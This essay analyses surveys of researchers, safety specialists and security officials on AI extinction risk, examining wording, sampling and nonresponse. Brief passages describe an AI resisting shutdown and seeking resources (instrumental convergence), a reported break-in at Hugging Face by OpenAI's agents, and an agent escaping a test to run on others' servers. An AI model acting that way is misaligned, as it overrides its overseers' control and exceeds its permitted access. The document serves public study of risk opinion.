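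In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed one of its questions. It had given LEAP, its monthly panel, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. No official statistic will show which description came true, so the institute decided to settle the matter by a panel vote. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, and the institute reported this predicted vote share as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

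Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure the candidate will win. By early December the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit to another critic, who writes as titotal.

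Two experts can expect the same share of panelists to choose "rapid" and still differ in how unpredictable they find AI. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. On average, this expert expects 23 percent of the votes to go to "rapid". A second expert is certain that progress will be somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that 23 percent of panelists will call it "rapid". Both can answer 23 percent, but only the first is very unsure about the future of AI. The earlier estimate of about 4 percent, for an expert who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, therefore applies to a hypothetical person and not to the panel.

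Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the list may have led others to see rapid change as normal. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

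The slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, looks less ambitious since AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. But that doesn't resolve the complaint about the list. Giving a random half of the panel a different list would show whether the list influenced people, and Murphy says the institute is testing such effects.

### Whether extinction questions plant the idea

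Some researchers think AI Impacts' questions are alarmist however they are worded. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He also thought such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any result could then be used to support alarming conclusions.

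Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true.

There is good reason to ask researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but that doesn't show that the question is neutral. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5 percent because the form has a blank to fill, and a headline may then describe them as an expert who fears it. When the UCL team asked an open question instead, only 3.4 percent of respondents named existential risk as their top worry.

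The different versions of the question are a better defense of the survey than Grace's reply. Dietterich's objection applies to the original question, but the three extinction questions don't tell respondents to assume HLMI, and their average answers were higher. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, and the version that came closest to naming one, the loss of control, got the highest answers. But "inability to control" says little about how extinction would happen. A full account of how an AI would kill everyone might lower the estimates by making respondents notice how many steps had to succeed, or raise them by making the story more vivid.

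The concern also persists under more precise definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute spent about six months defining the outcomes for its 2022 tournament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that earlier writers' definitions of AI risk had ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Under the institute's strict definition, the AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent by 2100, close to the 5 percent that AI Impacts got with much looser wording.

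The order of the questions might also affect the answers, since reading about extinction early could make people more worried about it. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents in 2023 rated more familiar dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. If the order mattered, the two halves should have answered differently. Critics can check whether they did, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized data.

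### Findings that hold under every wording

In 2023, researchers expected human-level AI sooner than they had in 2022, whether the question was about tasks or occupations and whether they supplied the dates or the probabilities. The expected date moved earlier by 11 to 48 years, depending on the wording. The direction of this change is more secure than any single date. Citing only 2047 as the year when researchers expected HLMI leaves out the results from other wordings, which were 2040, 2057 and 2116.

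When AI researchers answer in percentages, their median estimate for the chance of an extinction-level outcome is always small but well above zero. It has ranged from 2 percent, in Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, to 10 percent, when the question mentions control. In each of the four versions of the question that AI Impacts asked in 2023, more than a third of respondents gave at least 10 percent. In all of these results, the typical researcher sees extinction as possible but unlikely. A more exact claim, though, such as that fear of losing control has doubled the risk in researchers' minds, would depend on one choice of words.

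Researchers are also more hopeful than fearful however the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues cite a Generation Lab survey from the same year, which asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty percent were extremely optimistic and 52 percent somewhat optimistic, while 17 percent were pessimistic to some degree. The combined 72 percent is close to the AI Impacts figure, although the professors didn't have to estimate anything or imagine HLMI.

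About 70 percent of researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Half of the people who answered that question in 2023 saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The example could have attracted support from researchers who care about discrimination and not about extinction, but it made no measurable difference to the answers.

AI Impacts has not tested in its surveys how wording affects answers about unpredictability. 69 percent of respondents expected some AI systems to surprise people frequently, and 61 percent doubted that users would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices, but each question had only one version. Replacing "at least some" systems with "most" in the first, or "typical" systems with "the best" in the second, could change either figure a great deal.

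## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power, the mean answer was 16.2 percent. In March 2026, people waiting to hear a talk at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and their mean was 50.5 percent. Mentioning the loss of control had changed the researchers' mean by about three points, while asking different people seems to change it by more than thirty, although part of that gap comes from the slightly different question.

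### Five groups and nearly one question

Three of the groups in the table below work on the dangers of AI. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) sent a questionnaire in August 2020 to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. In May 2021 a shorter survey went to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI at organizations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 44 replied. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published.

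The last group is the Harvard audience, who had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed them for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the president of MIRI, co-wrote the book and gave the talk.

| Respondents | Date | Number | What they estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
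| Authors at leading AI venues (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 10% | 23% |
| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | Too little technical safety research makes the future drastically worse than it could have been | 20% | About 30% |
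| The same people | May 2021 | 44 | AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended makes it drastically worse | 30% | About 40% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | As in ESPAI, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

None of the other questions matches ESPAI's exactly. Kestin and Soares copied it but told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 5 percent without that assumption and 50 percent with it. Kestin and Soares also replaced the blank with seven ranges. Only one was below 5 percent, and the middle one was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which may have made high answers seem ordinary.

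The question at the summit covered nuclear war and pandemics and didn't mention AI. Including those risks should raise the answer, but stopping at 2100 should lower it. Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

In the 2020 and 2021 surveys, the outcome respondents were asked about included a comfortable world that had permanently lost most of its potential, even if nobody had died or lost power. One 2021 respondent found this confusing, since a future can be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible.

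A cleaner comparison uses the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which three groups rated in the same words. According to Kestin and Soares, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93 percent of the audience at the Harvard event before the talk began. AI improved a great deal between the two Harvard polls, but hardly enough to explain a 53-point difference at one university. The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with that title.

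### Safety specialists disagree with one another

The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to many of the same organizations nine months apart, yet the medians were 10 percent in the first and 20 to 30 percent in the second. The 2020 question should have produced the higher medians, because it also covered deliberate misuse of AI and failures of governance.

The answer format may explain some of this. Clarke and colleagues gave people a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, while the 2021 survey left a blank to fill in. A long list of small numbers makes small numbers seem normal, and the Harvard ranges may have had the opposite effect.

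The rest of the difference between the two surveys may come from a handful of respondents. In the 2021 survey, 5 of the 27 respondents who named their employer worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. On the question about AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended, the five from MIRI gave an average of 80 percent. Without them, the mean would have been about 35 percent instead of about 40. The organizer also worked at MIRI and had recently argued online that someone else's estimate of the risk was too low, which may have influenced respondents who had followed the discussion.

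Even this organizer overestimated how worried the field was. In 2017 the organizer predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10 percent chance of a disaster of this kind. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58 percent) did.

Still, specialists in AI safety are clearly more worried than other AI researchers, and differences in question wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The lowest estimate at the 2026 summit was 5 percent, which was the median among the authors surveyed in ESPAI. People who put the risk at one in a thousand rarely make it their career and are not invited to summits about it. A critic of the summit survey complained that the organizers had chosen people who shared a set of ideas, given them essays by the best-known advocates of those ideas, and then polled them. An organizer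 accepted the point about selection but thought that many respondents had answered before reading the essays.

Researchers' fame affects their answers much less than their specialty does. Grace and colleagues break down by seniority the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
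| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started their PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

The most-cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else, and those with the longest experience were somewhat less worried. Academics and people in industry had the same median on the extinction questions, 5 percent. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10 percent, twice that of researchers from Europe or North America. Asking only leading researchers would therefore give nearly the same answer as asking the rest, as long as they weren't chosen for their interest in the subject. Public statements attract people with that interest, which is one reason the statements express more alarm than the survey answers do.

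### The 85 percent who did not answer

About 15 percent of the people whom the ESPAI team invited in 2023 took part, and 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Based on the replies alone, the share of all invitees who would have given that answer could be anywhere from about 5.7 percent (38 percent of 15 percent), if none of the nonrespondents would have, to about 90.7 percent, if all of them would have.

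The true figure is very unlikely to be at either end of the possible range. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to see so large a risk, the share would be about 22 percent. It would fall below 10 percent only if fewer than about 5 percent of them held this view, compared with 38 percent of respondents. But readers need some reason to believe the two groups are more alike than that, and the team tried to provide one.

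The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who were afraid of extinction had no special reason to open it. The team also wrote to people in advance, sent at least four reminders, and paid $50 for a survey it estimated would take 16 minutes. Recipients could still have guessed the topic, because the email named some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys, which had attracted a lot of press.

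People could still leave after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 answered none of them. AI Impacts points out that these 492 could have seen at most three pages before having to answer something, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5 percent.

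Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

These gaps don't seem to have changed the results much. People in industry and highly cited researchers answered roughly as others did. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. More replies from Asia would probably have made the field look more worried, since researchers who studied there expected advanced AI sooner and gave extinction a higher probability.

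This kind of check can detect only differences that appear in public records, such as age, country and number of citations. Two professors who match on all three would look identical in the comparison, even if one filled in the form and the other deleted the email because they thought speculating about the future was a waste of time. Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and refused to answer them, would appear only as a senior academic.

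AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 percent of those who didn't reply to its survey did so because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10 percent, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share who see at least a 10 percent risk would fall only from 38 percent to about 35. Deliberate refusal would have to be several times more common to lower the share much further. The poll is too small to rule that out, but it would be surprising, since most people ignore most surveys because they are busy.

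The opposite suspicion is that worried people were more likely to respond. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Even if all of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, about 31 percent of the remaining respondents must have done so too. Among people who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

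That is good evidence that activists did not create the result. It also makes the result weaker as expert opinion, because the form's example of "a little" thought was "has come up in conversation a few times". Someone who has discussed human extinction only a few times is giving a first impression when they answer 5 percent, even if they know a great deal about training neural networks.

AI Impacts argues that the response rate was good for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found that a rate of around 10 percent is typical for those with more than 20,000 invitations, and the UCL team got about 4 percent. This is a fair defense of the team's effort, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

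### Funding and affiliation

Some critics distrust the survey because of who runs and pays for it. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its money into reducing existential risk. Some of these backers had supported earlier campaigns about the danger of AI, and some researchers suspected the movement had influenced how the survey asked about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies these campaigns, said some people in AI were uncomfortable with a focus on extinction at the expense of other issues.

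In its 2025 reply, AI Impacts said that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone. It said much of the money, about $100,000, had gone to respondents to raise the response rate and so reduce bias, and that it would be odd to then bias the survey on purpose. It also denied that its name attracted sympathizers. It said invitations with different logos and affiliations had received similar response rates, and that the 2016 survey, conducted when fewer people would have recognized the team, had produced the same 5 percent median for an extremely bad outcome.

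This reply works well against a charge of cheating, because anyone can read the questionnaire and analyze the anonymized answers, and the critics haven't pointed to a figure that the team falsified. The logo test is weaker, because two invitations can attract groups of the same size that hold different opinions.

The reply doesn't really answer Weiss-Blatt's complaint, which is about the choice of subject. If surveys about extinction are easy to fund, there will be more of them, and newspapers will have more figures on extinction than on, say, AI in hiring. Together, the surveys can then give a lopsided idea of what researchers think about, even if each one is honest. That is a reason to fund surveys on other subjects too, but it doesn't make the 5 percent figure wrong.

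### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why researchers' estimates differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and members of a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the study. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about 9 percent (at most ten people) were safety researchers.

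Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that came up in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. The table gives six of the nine statements.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
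| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

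(The paper's abstract gives 78 percent for the first statement.)

Field found that the answers tended to reflect one of two outlooks. Some people see AI as a controllable tool. They expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think people can switch them off, consider the risks overstated, and want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself, and they want developers to be more cautious.

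These tendencies overlap. Seventy-seven percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought such risks were overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably do so if they thought the danger was real but smaller than the headlines suggest. The 77 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of alarm, since even a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could agree that researchers should be concerned.

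The two outlooks also differ on what can be predicted. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool expects it to do what its user tells it to, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may be unable to predict its next move but still expect it to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell argues for this expectation about the off switch. It is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

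Few respondents knew the term. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16 percent or so knew a little about it.

However, a researcher can understand the idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must therefore have reached the conclusion without studying the theory. Field's test partly measures whether people have read the writings of one community, and an engineer who had worked out the argument alone would appear ignorant of it.

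### Whether knowledge or concern comes first

People who knew more of the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching researchers about AI safety would make them more concerned, and surveys of all AI researchers would understate how concerned the well-informed ones are.

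Concern may just as easily lead people to read the literature. People who find the idea of dangerous AI frightening are more likely to read papers about scalable oversight than people who find it silly. The safety researchers in the sample had already chosen to apply for a fellowship on the subject. Their friends and employers are also likely to share their views, which could affect what they read and what they believe.

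The connection is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring this shows that only about 5 percent of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other, so almost all of the difference between worried and unworried respondents must come from something else.

Field ran an experiment that could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to show that the readings had caused the increase. This is weak evidence against the idea that the skeptics lack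 only information, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per passage, and reading an excerpt for five minutes can't teach someone much about a field.

Some respondents thought the future was too unpredictable for the warnings to be credible. One, who took uncertainty about AI as a reason to worry less, complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph" and said that trends can't be used to predict the future.

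The Harvard event had a larger effect. After a talk of about 13 minutes and roughly 50 minutes of discussion and questions, the audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though their answers were anonymous.

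The hour-long talk raised the audience's mean estimate by about 6 points, from a starting point 34 points above the mean for AI researchers. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the danger gave about the same estimates as people who had read little, so knowledge doesn't seem to explain why this audience was so worried. They came because the subject already troubled them, or because they are the kind of people it would trouble.

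The best evidence from a large group is ambiguous. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. In a much starker comparison in the same appendix, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. But the appendix also lists a median of 5 percent for that outcome among those who had thought a lot, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10.

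The 71 percent figure is probably the mistaken one. If it were right, only about 3 percent of the people who had thought a moderate amount about the subject could have answered 10 percent or more, which would make them far less worried than either of the other groups. The smaller difference, 9 percent against 5 percent, is safer to use. The team warns that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

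Persuasion and selection probably both play a part, with persuasion working mostly on newcomers and selection explaining more of the gap between specialists and everyone else. To measure the effect of knowledge properly, a study would have to assign researchers at random to a serious course on AI safety, including the best objections, and ask for their estimates a year later. A course that covered only the warnings would test persuasion instead.

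### People who work in national security

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American specialists in defense, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy, almost all from outside AI research, between April and July 2026. Eighty-seven percent work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and some are retired generals. They have less to gain than AI company staff from exaggerating what AI can do, and more experience judging threats.

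The respondents' median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, and 87 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. The survey closed on 15 July, before they could have read about the summer's best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI described on 21 July.

Only one in four of these officials gave a double-digit probability to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. In ESPAI, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least 10 percent to outcomes as bad as extinction, mostly without a deadline. The officials evidently think that people could lose control of an AI system without a global disaster, which is plausible if "outside human control" includes an agent that escapes from a test and runs for a week on someone else's servers. Their 33 percent for loss of control therefore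 doesn't show that they are more worried than the researchers, whose 5 percent was for extinction.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people for their survey through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They invited 350 people and paid $150 for each completed survey. More than 93 percent of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are hardly typical of national security officials. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project. In the foreword, a retired general and the head of the institute that ran the survey write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". But inviting more people from the same networks reduces only the effect of chance, not any bias in the networks.

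When respondents ranked threats to the United States, 72 percent put hostile use of AI, such as making biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came next, at 51 percent, and 39 percent chose gradually handing decisions over to AI. Like the researchers in the UCL survey and the specialists in the Delphi study, they worried a great deal about what people would do with AI.

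They were less sure whether anyone could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits. Forty-eight percent said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. Many wrote that the government underestimated how fast AI was improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The gap in America's defenses they chose most often, at 59 percent, was the speed of its response.
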